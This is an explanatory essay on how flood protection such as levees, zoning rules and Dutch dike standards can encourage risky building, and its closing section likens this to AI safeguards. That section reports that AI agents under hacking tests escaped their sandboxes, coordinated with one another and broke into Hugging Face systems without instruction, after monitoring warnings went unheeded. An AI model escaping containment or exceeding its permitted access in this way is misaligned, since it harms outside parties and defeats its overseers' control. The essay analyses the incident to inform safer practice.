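The building rules have the same gap. The requirement to raise new houses, which produced most of the benefit in Florida, does not apply behind accredited levees unless a state or town adds its own.

### Building just outside the line

When rules apply only inside a mapped zone, developers can avoid them by building just outside it. Georgina Sanchez and co-authors found that building across the United States is concentrated just outside the mapped flood zone. This does not prove that the rules caused the pattern, since many people like to live near water and the strip just outside the zone is the closest they can get without extra rules.

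Comparing homes on either side of a flood-zone boundary helps to separate the effects of land-use limits from those of risk warnings. Sun, Noonan and Richardson (2026), in *Impacts of flood zoning policies on housing markets*, studied about 77,000 Texas homes within 50 metres of boundaries that had not moved since 2014. Homes just inside the zone were two to five years older on average and about 2% smaller, as one would expect if developers had preferred to build outside it. In inland counties, tax assessors valued homes inside the zone about 2% higher than similar homes outside, which suggests that the rules had made housing there scarcer or more expensive to build. In coastal counties, there was no clear difference in assessed value.

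The Texas results are weaker evidence than Florida's. The study uses modern boundaries, which officials may have drawn around older neighbourhoods, and assessors' estimates instead of sale prices. It also covers only homes that existed in 2014, so it shows how housing differs across the boundary but not how many houses the rules prevented.

Moving a house across the line may do little good. Among the coastal homes in the Texas sample, those just inside had an average 18% chance of at least 15 centimetres of flooding over 30 years, compared with 14% for those just outside. Ostriker and Russo estimate that raising a house cuts its expected damage by 55%. Combining the two figures gives a rough comparison:

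- Raised house just inside: 18 × 0.45 = 8.1
- Ordinary house just outside: 14

If floods were equally deep on both sides of the line, a house exempt from the rules would suffer over 70% more damage than one that complied with them. This calculation combines evidence from two states, so the exact figure means little, but it shows how drawing a line can lead people to build houses on slightly safer ground but in a much more vulnerable form.

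In Florida, building new houses outside the regulated zone instead of inside it seems to have reduced damage, by 15% according to the model. But the model uses one average level of damage for all the unregulated land in a neighbourhood. If the new houses were built mostly at the edge of the zone, where the risk is higher than that average, the true reduction was smaller.

### California's 200-year requirement

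California's 2007 flood laws required the yearly letter and also raised the standard of flood protection for new building. In the Sacramento and San Joaquin valleys, cities and counties may not approve most new development on urban floodplains without protection against a 200-year flood. An area counts as urban if it has at least 10,000 residents or is likely to within ten years. A city or county can approve a project if existing levees give this protection, if the project itself will supply it, or if the local flood agency is making adequate progress towards the standard. The law originally gave urban areas behind the main state levees until 2025 to meet it.

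A higher threshold limits growth where nobody can afford to meet it. It also reduces the chance of a flood too large for the levee during a 30-year mortgage from 26% to 14%. But once a district meets the threshold, the requirement no longer limits building, regardless of how deep the water would be or how many houses are already there.

Suppose the levee in the invented town holds back only the 100-year flood. The town loses an average of 4 of its 400 houses a year, and the law blocks further building. The town then raises the levee to the 200-year standard, which cuts the average loss to 2 houses a year. Councillors can now approve another 400 houses. If they do, the average loss returns to 4 houses a year, and the worst possible loss doubles to 800.

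The need to pay for a levee can lead a town to allow more houses behind it. A council short of money may charge developers a fee for each new house, so it needs new houses to fund the levee. The adequate-progress rule makes this easier because it lets developers build before the levee is finished. Without the fees, existing residents might have kept their weaker levee, so the bargain is not obviously bad for them, but it means the law encourages the growth it seemed to limit.

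The levees in Natomas, a Sacramento district, were meant to make room for development. Building there largely stopped in 2008, after federal officials concluded that the levees fell short of even the 100-year standard and put the district back in the high-risk zone. It resumed in 2015, before the stronger levees were finished. The federal standard caused the halt, not the state's 200-year rule, but the case shows that a limit can hold for several years where demand is strong, and that it may last only until the levee work is well under way.

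The state law's effect on building across the valleys is much harder to determine. Comparing the number of new houses before and after 2007 would mislead, because the housing crash cut construction sharply at about the same time. A fairer test would compare towns just above the 10,000 threshold with towns just below it, where the 100-year standard still applies, and count houses by how deeply they would flood if the levee failed.

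### Why local governments weaken limits

A council that refuses a suburb can give up a lot of revenue, because some of the most valuable sites are on floodplains. Burby saw this lost revenue as one reason for weak local limits. Samoray, Hino and colleagues (2024), in *Housing amenity and affordability shape floodplain development*, found that 21% of the most expensive fifth of coastal homes stand on the floodplain, compared with 12% of the middle fifth. Over the past two decades, communities where floodplain homes are expensive by local standards have built more of them than communities where they are cheap.

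Inland, the cheapest homes are the most likely to be on the floodplain. A council that limits building there may lose less tax revenue, but it also loses some of the housing that poorer residents can afford. In Environmental Health News' *Flood risks and housing shortages create tough choices for U.S. cities*, Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, described the conflict between the need to build many more homes and the need to stop putting people in danger. In Ostriker and Russo's model, this conflict arises because Florida's rules raised house prices outside the flood zone as buyers moved there.

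Limits can also erode one plot at a time. Ostriker and Russo (2025), in *The Shape of Regulation*, tracked the outlines of Florida's flood zones over about forty years. They measured how ragged each zone was by dividing its area by that of the smallest shape without dents or holes that would enclose it. On the first maps, zones in built-up neighbourhoods were no more ragged than zones in empty ones. By 2017, zones were clearly more ragged where more land had been built on, as would happen if owners had been getting their own plots removed from them.

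A plot might leave the zone for a good reason, such as the owner having raised the ground or shown that the map was wrong. But the changes were unrelated to a neighbourhood's flood risk, and laser surveys in Miami-Dade County found no link between the ragged outlines and raised ground. Ostriker and Russo treat this as suggestive evidence that owners' incentives shape the maps. They also found that 80% of the land had kept its original status, so the changes weakened the limit without destroying it.

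### Whether prices can do the same work

A fee for building permits can deter building that is worth less to a household than the fee, while still allowing other building. Households would not need to know anything about floods to respond to it. In the invented town, $1,500 a year is equivalent to a single payment of $30,000 at an interest rate of 5%. If the town charged $30,000 for each permit, a household that gained $500 a year from building, worth $10,000 on the same terms, would not build. A household that gained $5,000 a year would pay the fee and build.

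Insurance premiums are a poor substitute for such a charge. Owners start paying them only after the developer has chosen the site and sold the house, and many can avoid them by going uninsured. Premiums have also been too low. Ostriker and Russo cite a 2021 estimate that expected flood damage in Florida was about four times the premiums charged for it. But when premiums rose under Risk Rating 2.0, some households dropped their cover.

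Albarracín and Hyde's experiment suggested that buyers may not notice a premium when they choose a house, either. Ostriker and Russo's tax performs so well partly because their model assumes that buyers treat a dollar of tax the same as a dollar of the house's price. A charge paid by the developer comes closer to that assumption because it would be part of the price.

Setting the right charge depends on an accurate estimate of the flood risk. If faulty construction had made the true chance of a flood 1 in 50 a year instead of 1 in 200, the right charge would have been $120,000, and the $30,000 charge would have allowed many houses that should not have been built. A warning based on the same estimate would also have understated the risk. But a rule against bedrooms below the likely water level would still have protected residents while they slept.

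### What a combination would need

A firm land-use limit makes most sense where a levee failure would quickly put deep water into houses, because a mistake there can kill people. The limit should depend on how deep that water would be. It should also stay in force after the levee is accredited, because accreditation makes a flood less likely but doesn't make the water any shallower. A state could set the limit better than a council under pressure to grow, provided that exemptions required evidence of lower risk and not just of a levee under construction.

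Where flooding would be shallower and mainly threaten property, a charge that rises gradually with the expected damage would avoid both the blanket costs of Florida's rules and the crowding at the edge of the zone. The developer would have to pay it before receiving a permit, and someone with no stake in the new houses would have to estimate the chance that the levee fails.

Before buying, people would still need a warning of how likely a flood is and how deep it could be. Even if the charge is set correctly, a family has to decide whether it can get out in time, and neither the charge nor the limit will have applied to houses already behind the levee.

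## Dutch flood standards with explicit targets for individual risk

Warnings, building limits and charges all depend on an estimate of the risk behind a levee. Dutch law sets a maximum for that risk. Since 2017, it has capped the yearly chance that each stretch of dike lets in a flood, based partly on the chance that a person living behind the dike would die.

About 9 million people in the Netherlands live on land that could flood, and that land produces about 70% of national income, according to a 2023 letter to parliament from the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management (*Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*).

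### From water levels to flood probabilities

In 1953 a storm surge flooded some 2,000 square kilometres of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Until then the Dutch, like the early levee builders of New Orleans, had raised their dikes to match the highest water they had seen. After the disaster the government set up the Delta Commission, which proposed choosing the design water level by its probability instead. In the densely populated west, dikes would have to withstand a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. Along the upper Rhine and Meuse, the standard was later 1 in 1,250, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. Each standard covered a whole dike ring, the connected dikes, dunes and high ground around an area.

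A standard of this kind gives the probability of a water level, but residents need to know the probability of a flood. A dike can fail before the water reaches its design level, as four of the floodwalls in New Orleans did, or it can withstand higher water than it was designed for. A longer dike is also more likely to fail, because it has more places where the soil may be weak. If a dike ring consists of 100 stretches, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 100.

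New standards took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. They divide the main defences into segments along which the threat and the consequences of a breach are roughly the same, and set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each segment. A flood counts if it causes deaths or substantial economic damage. This usually means an average depth of at least 20 centimetres in one neighbourhood, as Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid, a Dutch network of flood protection specialists, explains in its guide to the standards.

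The old standards were based on the chance of a given water level, while the new ones limit the chance of a flood. This is why some of the new limits look weaker in South Holland, where the dike ring had a standard of 1 in 10,000 and its segments now have limits ranging from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. The network thinks the new requirements are stricter in practice for almost all segments, mainly because they account for the length of the defences. However, it finds the comparison difficult and reports that South Holland's old defences may have been strong enough to keep the chance of a flood near 1 in 100,000.

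Focusing on water levels had left some weaknesses in place. The Room for the River programme lowered high water by giving rivers more space, which mostly helped where dikes were too low. The ministry writes that many river dikes have since turned out to be too weak as well. One cause is piping, in which water seeps under a dike and carries sand away.

### A floor for everyone behind a dike

The first basis for the standards is a minimum level of protection that applies to everyone. Individual risk, the yearly chance that a person at a given place dies in a flood, may be no higher than 1 in 100,000. The formula is

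individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction).

Mortality is the chance that someone present during the flood dies. The evacuation fraction is the average share of people who leave the area before the water arrives. Moving upstairs does not count as leaving.

Suppose mortality is 1% and half the residents get out. The highest permitted probability of flooding is then

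0.00001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year.

Past floods suggest mortality of around 1%, but it can reach 10% in a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes), where water rises quickly after a breach. The same calculation gives very different limits for different places.

| Mortality | Nobody evacuated | Half evacuated | 90% evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (small, deep polder) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
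| 1% (large, deep polder) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% (shallow polder) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid explains that planners calculate mortality for each neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood at greatest risk determines the limit for the whole segment. If half the people evacuate and mortality is 1% throughout a polder, the limit is 1 in 500. If mortality is 5% in one deep corner, the limit tightens to 1 in 2,500. Planners base the evacuation fraction on several scenarios, always including a flood without warning. It is relatively low in the crowded areas near the coast.

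This minimum level of protection determines the standard for only about a third of flood-defence segments. The others need a lower probability of flooding because so much property or so many lives are at stake.

### The cost-benefit optimum

The second basis is a calculation that the mathematician David van Dantzig developed for the Delta Commission in the 1950s. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces expected flood losses. The best height minimises the sum of the building cost and the expected losses.

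A simplified version shows how the answer depends on what stands behind the dike. Let X be the height added to a dike in metres, c the cost of each metre, P the yearly probability of a flood, D the damage it would do, and r the interest rate used to convert future losses into today's money. Total cost is

K = cX + P × D ÷ r.

Suppose each extra metre makes a flood ten times less likely. It is worth building higher until the next centimetre costs as much as the losses it would prevent. At that point

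P = c × r ÷ (2.3 × D),

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If a metre costs €100 million, a flood would do €10 billion of damage and the interest rate is 5.5%, the best probability is about 1 in 4,200 a year. If the damage doubles to €20 billion, the best probability halves to about 1 in 8,400, which takes another 30 centimetres of dike and costs €30 million.

The calculation behind the 2017 standards used an interest rate of 5.5%, economic growth of 1.9% a year, and a value of €6.7 million for each death and €12,500 for each person affected. It also included the fixed costs of dike work, which make it cheaper to strengthen a dike substantially every few decades than to add a little every year. The probability of flooding slowly rises between reinforcements as the land sinks and the water gets higher. The law therefore sets two flood probabilities for each segment. When the probability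 reaches the first, called the alert value, the dike's managers can start preparing to strengthen the dike. The second, called the lower threshold, is the highest probability the law allows.

Planners have not always followed the calculation closely. The Delta Commission calculated an optimal flood probability for Central Holland of 1 in 125,000 a year, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. Because the estimate was uncertain, the Commission instead recommended a water level with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. It assumed that the dikes would have some strength in reserve and that a flood would not do the maximum damage.

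*Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* compared an updated version of van Dantzig's method with the official optimum for the 2017 standards on 73 segments and found good agreement. The agreement supports the method of calculation, but both sets of results could still rest on wrong estimates of flood damage.

The standard is based on the cost-benefit optimum if that is stricter than the floor for individual risk. In South Holland, it can be much stricter. With an annual flood probability of 1 in 30,000, mortality of 1% and no evacuation, a resident's chance of dying is about 1 in 3 million a year, a thirtieth of the legal maximum.

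### Many deaths at once

The third basis is group risk, the chance that a single flood kills a large number of people. If all 9 million people on floodable land faced the maximum individual risk, floods would kill an average of 90 people a year. Most years would have no deaths, but a rare disaster might kill thousands.

Under a common rule for judging group risk, a disaster with ten times as many deaths is acceptable only if it is a hundred times less likely. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter, applies this rule and finds that the risk before the new standards was above levels usually considered acceptable. Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid estimates that once all defences comply, the yearly chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people will be about 1 in 100,000, which it considers low enough for the country as a whole. The government still took the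 potential for many deaths into account when it set the standards for six segments in the southwest, where the rivers meet the sea.

### The first assessment

The managers of the defences had assessed all 237 segments against the new standards by the end of 2022. *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), a report by the responsible inspectorate, the Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, sorts the segments into five categories.

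| Category | Meaning | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Comfortably meets both values | 3% |
| A | Meets both values | 25% |
| B | Meets the lower threshold but not the alert value | 10% |
| C | Fails both values | 36% |
| D | Fails both values by a wide margin | 26% |

Only 38% of segments met the legal standard. That figure makes the dikes sound worse than they are, because one weak spot or faulty lock can make a whole segment fail the assessment, and 49 of the verdicts were provisional. The government expected many segments to fall short, because it had based the standards on conditions in 2050 and given managers until then to comply. The inspectorate adds that dikes often prove stronger than expected once engineers refine their calculations.

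In 2020 about 78% of people behind the dikes already had the minimum protection, up from 75% in 2014. This share can be higher than the 38% because many failing segments fall short of a stricter standard based on property or group risk.

The assessment could not give exact probabilities because the calculation tools were not yet good enough. For some segments, it produced flood probabilities so high that the specialists' network examined them separately in *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1*.

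The ministry estimated in 2023 that almost 2,000 of the country's 3,500 kilometres of main defences needed work to meet the standards, at a cost of €15.7–32.9 billion by 2050. It gave only a 70% chance that the true cost would fall in that range. Existing agreements would provide €12.6 billion. *Dutch riskbased flood protection program* (2016) reports that the national strengthening programme, which began before the new standards, initially listed just 748 kilometres.

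Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports a more recent estimate of 1,400 kilometres and €14–23 billion. The ministry had said the distance might fall, since most segments need work on only part of their length. But the national fund for all large water projects is €12 billion short of the €40 billion it needs by 2050. About ten years into the programme, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres met the standard. Finishing on time would require completing nearly 50 kilometres a year, about twice the pace so far.

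Defences can also get worse during this work. In the 2023 assessment, all six storm surge barriers met a separate requirement to close reliably. The barrier near Rotterdam is allowed to fail once in 100 closures. A senior adviser at the national public works agency said in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* that two of the six did not meet their legal requirements in 2025. He blamed overdue maintenance, including old software.

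### Whether the targets counter the levee effect

The standards respond differently to growth. Suppose the number of people and houses behind a dike quadruples, while mortality and the evacuation fraction stay the same. The table applies the floor, the simplified cost-benefit formula and the common rule for group risk to this case.

| Basis for the standard | Permitted chance of a flood | Resulting average yearly loss |
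|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | Unchanged | Four times as high |
| Cost-benefit optimum | A quarter of the old chance | Unchanged |
| Group risk | A sixteenth of the old chance | A quarter of the old loss |

Individual risk does not depend on the number of neighbours, so total losses could still grow with the town if the individual-risk floor were the only standard. The cost-benefit optimum would prevent that, and would rule out the case in which growth cancels the levee's benefit. The group-risk criterion is the strictest of the three, but it influenced the standards of only six segments. None of the three limits the worst possible loss, which still quadruples.

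Growth could also make evacuation harder, because evacuation depends partly on road capacity. If congestion cut the share of people evacuated from 50% to 20% in the worked case, the permitted probability would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 800.

The ministry attributes the poor results along the rivers partly to standards that were raised because towns and businesses there had grown. The planners also allowed for growth expected by 2050, so they are strengthening some dikes partly to protect future residents. This is sensible if those people are coming anyway, since raising the dikes later would mean paying the fixed costs again. But a legal commitment to protect future growth may also encourage it, in the way Kydland and Prescott described.

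Dutch dike funding could add to this effect. Under the national programme, central government covers half the cost of strengthening a dike, all the regional water authorities together cover 40%, and the authority that manages the dike covers 10%. In the example above, the local water authority would pay €3 million of the extra €30 million for the dike, and the municipality that approved the new houses would pay nothing directly. Local and federal government split the costs similarly in New Orleans.

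It would be hard to measure whether the standards attract building, because planners set stricter standards where they expected more growth. Faster building in those places would not show that the standards caused it. The 2017 law tightened the standards more in some places than in others, so researchers could compare house building before and after the change behind segments that have similar growth forecasts but different standards because one polder is deeper than the other.

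A more immediate weakness is that flood protection can lag behind new building. Houses can go up within a few years, but the law requires a review of the standards only every twelve years, and strengthening the dikes may take decades. If a district grows faster than planners forecast, its residents live with too high a risk until the dike is strengthened.

### Letting water and soil steer where to build

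These standards do not stop municipalities from building in deep polders. In 2022 the Dutch government announced that water and soil would steer land-use decisions, which would have made flooding, subsidence and water supply reasons to build elsewhere. In 2024 the next government softened the principle to taking water and soil into account.

In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, who advises the government on flood protection and fresh water, gave ministers the results of a six-yearly review. According to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), he warned that technology alone would not be enough and that people would have to change how they live in the delta. The review calls for keeping land along the rivers free soon so that bottlenecks can be widened. Much of the rest concerns drought, heavy rain and salt water moving inland.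 IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* reports that the government is under pressure to reconsider controversial housing projects in low-lying polders.

The economic case for continuing to build behind strong dikes is serious. Once a strong dike protects a large area, one more house adds little to the cost of protection. In the simplified calculation, each additional €300,000 of property justifies spending only about €1,300 more on the dike. That is a small amount in a country where housing competes for space with farming, nature and new energy projects, as Deltaprogramma (2026) notes. Moving the houses to higher ground could easily cost more.

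That calculation leaves out several factors that depend on the exact site. Deeper floodwater kills more people, and one neighbourhood that would flood deeply can tighten the standard for an entire dike segment. Houses built close to a dike also make it harder to widen later. The ministry's estimates for strengthening a kilometre of dike range from €6.7 million to €22.8 million across dike managers, and it names nearby buildings as one reason for such differences. The Deltaprogramma (2026) plan for 2027 therefore proposes reserving space along all large waters for future dike work. A dike also doesn't protect against a cloudburst inside the polder, where the rainwater must be stored or drained.

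These objections support restricting building on the deepest land and on strips beside dikes and rivers, but they do not justify a ban throughout the low-lying half of the country. A municipality could also allow houses in a moderately deep polder only if each has an upper floor that would stay dry in a flood, which would lower mortality without waiting for a stronger dike. This would help most where there is little time to evacuate.

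### What residents know about the numbers

Like land-use limits, the standards protect people who know nothing about them, so the mistaken beliefs that Mol and colleagues found among Dutch homeowners do not affect the height of the dikes.

But they may change how many people leave. In the worked example, a flood probability of 1 in 500 meets the standard only because half the residents evacuate. If 20% left, individual risk would be 1.6 in 100,000, well above the legal maximum. The calculation therefore depends on people knowing when to leave and being able to.

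The choice of figure also affects how residents judge their risk. A resident behind the same dike has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year and a 6% chance of seeing at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. Someone told only the first figure could reasonably decide to ignore flooding, even though they could still lose their house.

Residents can look up the assessment of their segment on a public website. But for a household behind a segment in category D, the legal standard describes the protection it should have by 2050. Its current chance of flooding is higher than that standard allows, and the first assessment was not precise enough to show exactly how much higher.

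## Damage studies and incident reports: when protection makes failure worse

The Dutch formula for individual risk multiplies the chance of a flood by the share of people present who would die in it. A stronger dike lowers the chance of a flood, but any dike can raise the share who die, because water from a breach arrives faster, and often stands deeper, than water spreading from an unconfined river. A breach can therefore do more harm than the flood that would have happened without the dike, even if nobody has moved in since it was built. FEMA's *Living With Levees* warns residents that damage after a levee fails can exceed what they would have suffered without one.

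That warning is about a single flood, but a levee's effect over many years also includes the floods it stops. The National Research Council cites an estimate that levees on the lower Mississippi prevented more than $110 billion of damage during the 2011 floods.

### How a breach does its damage

A levee holds water above the land, and when part of the levee collapses, the water drops through the gap. Ignoring friction, it reaches a speed of

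v = √(2gh),

where h is the height of the river above the land and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. A river standing 1 metre above the land would pour in at 4.4 metres per second, and one standing 4 metres above it at 8.9.

The volume of water increases even more steeply, because a higher river also fills more of the gap. A common engineering estimate of the flow, in cubic metres per second, is 1.7 × the width of the gap × h^1.5, where h is the river's height above the land and both are in metres. Through a gap 100 metres wide, a river 1 metre above the land would take about eight hours to cover 10 square kilometres to a depth of half a metre, and a river 4 metres above the land about one hour. These times are rough, since the flow weakens as the land fills and strengthens as the water widens the gap. But they help explain why the American Society of Civil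 Engineers booklet *So, You Live Behind a Levee!* warns that a sudden breach can swamp a large area with little or no notice.

The levee also keeps water from draining out. ASCE explains that even ordinary rain and snowmelt would collect behind a levee without culverts or pumps to carry them to the river. After a breach, the levee's intact sections can trap floodwater for weeks, as in New Orleans, and the pumps may be under water.

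Levees also make a breach worse by raising the water level. In the physical model of a river that ProPublica built for *To See How Levees Increase Flooding, We Built Our Own*, the water between levees ran faster as well as higher.

### A levee district on the Mississippi

In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (2016), Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues weighed the benefits and harms of levees in the Sny Island district, which covers 459 square kilometres of floodplain. They had outlined their method in a 2014 conference paper, *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts*. One model simulated the river's flow along 134 kilometres of channel, and another the spread of water over the land. They simulated each size of flood with the present levees, without the Sny levees, and with breaches based on estimated probabilities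 of levee failure.

They then used FEMA's damage software to estimate the losses building by building, and included crops and utilities. For each property,

yearly benefit = average yearly damage without the levees − average yearly damage with them.

A negative result means the levees have raised the property's risk. The calculation compares the same buildings with and without levees, so the result doesn't depend on anyone moving there because of the levees.

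The levees prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farming and a small number of low-lying properties, but they raised the risk for up to 31% of homes and 22% of commercial buildings. These buildings were mainly on higher ground at the inland edge of the floodplain, where floods had been shallow and very rare. The levees raised the river by an average of 1.2–1.5 metres in a 100-year flood, and if a levee fails when the river is that high, the water can reach these buildings.

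Two invented houses show how this can happen.

| House | Average yearly loss without levee | Average yearly loss with levee |
|---|---|---|
| Low ground near the river | 1 in 10 × $60,000 = $6,000 | 1 in 100 × $240,000 = $2,400 |
| Higher ground inland | 1 in 500 × $30,000 = $60 | 1 in 100 × $60,000 = $600 |

The levee makes the inland house's risk ten times as high but saves the two households a combined $3,060 a year. Savings also far exceeded losses in the Sny Island figures. The properties that were worse off faced a total of $562,500 a year in added damage, about 1% of the damage prevented. The finding that levees harmed nearly a third of homes is a count of the homes made worse off, so it does not show that the levees did more harm than good.

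The results depend on how well the researchers estimated the chance of a breach and how they turned a few simulated floods into a yearly average. *Behind the Levee*, a summary from Pinter's university, UC Davis, lists 2-, 5-, 100- and 400-year floods, while the conference paper describes the largest as a 500-year flood. Neither lists a flood between the 5-year and the 100-year, although floods in that range could do much of the damage on an unprotected floodplain. The study also counts property damage but not deaths, so it leaves out much of the harm a sudden rush of water can do.

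According to UC Davis, Pinter thinks the same risks and benefits apply to many levee systems worldwide. The mechanism probably applies elsewhere, but the 31% comes from one largely agricultural district, and the share in other places will depend on how many buildings stand near the edge of the floodplain. Pinter also suggests that levees are appropriate where the property they protect is concentrated, valuable and already there. The Sny levees do not fit this test neatly, because most of their benefit goes to farming, which is spread out. Whether they are still worth having depends on what they cost to maintain and how they affect neighbouring areas.

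The $562,500 figure excludes those neighbours. According to UC Davis, the Sny levees could raise the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. PreventionWeb describes complaints from Missouri residents that farms behind lower levees flooded while land in the Sny district stayed dry. It reports that a $500,000 Army Corps of Engineers model has since given those complaints some scientific support.

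Preliminary work by Wang, in *Flood Your Neighbors*, suggests the same. After the Mississippi flood of 1993, farming declined most in flooded counties that had no levees but were next to counties that did. Some of that decline may reflect their own lack of levees, so the useful comparison is with flooded counties that had neither levees nor leveed neighbours.

### What makes a failure worse

A failure is likely to do more harm when it is abrupt, because people have no time to leave or move their belongings. It is also likely to do more harm when people have given up their own precautions. Breen, Kebede and König (2022) write in *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* that flood defences can leave people unaware and underprepared, although surveys of protected households have given mixed results.

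When everyone depends on the same protection, a failure also affects them all at once. If 200 houses each have their own flood barrier, with an independent 1 in 200 chance of failing each year, one house floods in an average year. If a single levee with the same chance of failure replaces the barriers, the average is still one house a year, but when the levee fails, all 200 flood on the same night, which can overwhelm the rescuers.

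### Isolated AI tests that were not isolated

AI developers use safeguards to make misuse of their systems, or misbehaviour by them, less likely or less harmful. These include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering or monitoring what it does, and testing it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside.

In July 2026, a sandbox failed at OpenAI while the company was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it never intended to release. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and they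 were trying to solve the test tasks.

OpenAI has also reported less severe incidents. In tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, its models reached the public internet under reduced safeguards that OpenAI says did not reflect ordinary use. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the July case the most severe of its kind that it has found, so that case is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of what usually happens.

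The failure was less abrupt than a levee breach. In May, agents first obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. Levees can also give warning, such as when water seeps through the bank or bubbles up on the landward side. In both cases, the damage can come quickly after a long period when someone could have prevented it.

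Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together, and about 700 took part in the attack. The sandboxes relied on some of the same internal infrastructure, so they were more like one levee than 1,200 separate barriers. OpenAI concludes that security controls need to be independent of one another. A model in public use could have a similar problem. Its users depend on the same model and often the same safeguards, so one weakness could expose many of them at once.

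Independent evidence about the missed warnings is limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

### Whether isolation led to riskier tests

OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards it uses for the public. It says the tests were meant to measure the models' full hacking ability, and safeguards that stopped the models from trying would have hidden it. The company says it needs the result to decide what safeguards a model should have before release. Its stated reason is therefore different from that of a household that drops its flood insurance because it trusts the levee, though the two decisions look similar.

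OpenAI probably would not have run such tests on the open internet, so isolation may well have made them acceptable. But a sandbox is meant to make risky activity possible, just as a levee is meant partly to make a floodplain usable. The sandbox would have had a levee effect if OpenAI had trusted the isolation too much and therefore dropped precautions that were compatible with the measurement. The published explanation does not settle whether this happened, but records of how staff approved the tests and which extra precautions they rejected could.

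The restart in July is a stronger sign of misplaced trust. On 5 and 6 July, after finding that agents had compromised an internal system, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the isolation failed again the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July problem did not know how significant the agents' earlier communication was. They may therefore have trusted the repair because they lacked information that others in the company had, rather than because they knew the risk and dismissed it.

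OpenAI itself judged, after the event, that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If it is right, the absence of safeguards mattered, whatever the reason for it, and monitoring the agents without blocking them might have protected outsiders while still allowing the measurement.

### Relying on AI advice

People who use AI systems may also drop their own precautions by checking the work less carefully. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 documents a day, 50 of which contain a serious error, and finds 80% of the errors. A new AI filter finds 90% of the errors and leaves the rest to the clerk. The clerk may stay as careful as before, or relax and find only 20% of the errors that the filter misses.

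| Situation | Errors missed by careful clerk | Errors missed by relaxed clerk |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | — |
| Filter working | 1 | 4 |
| Filter not working, clerk unaware | 10 | 40 |

As in the invented town, protection can improve the average result while making the worst day worse. A relaxed clerk with a working filter misses fewer errors than a careful clerk without one, but on a day when the filter fails unnoticed, the relaxed clerk misses four times as many as the careful one. The office would be worse off on average only if the filter failed on more than one day in six.

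Comparing people with and without AI while it is working well would show the improvement but not the danger of relying on it. An experiment would need to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for some weeks, plant known errors, and then let the AI fail without telling them. If those used to the AI caught fewer errors than the others, that would show they had come to rely on it too much. Openly withdrawing the AI would instead test whether they had lost the skill to do the work themselves. The July incident cannot replace such an experiment because it was a containment failure and has no comparison group.

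### Where the comparison with rivers fails

Repairing a levee makes it safer against the same river, but fixing one flaw in software may only send an attacker looking for the next. The July agents, for example, found new weaknesses in AI safeguards after OpenAI had closed those it knew about.

The number of attempts matters too. If a safeguard stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts to get past it, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

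1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63, or 63%.

A levee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would take 1,000 years to reach the same figure, but a large group of agents could make 1,000 attempts far sooner. The calculation may also understate the risk, because the July agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's failed attempt could help another succeed.

People can repair software faster than flood defences. OpenAI took the compromised internal system offline on the day it confirmed the problem, whereas the Netherlands expects to need decades to strengthen its dikes. A company can also withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, though it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But a quick response depends on noticing the failure, and software failures can be less obvious than floods. Eleven days passed between the agents reaching the internet on 8 July and the alert that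 led OpenAI to investigate the attack.

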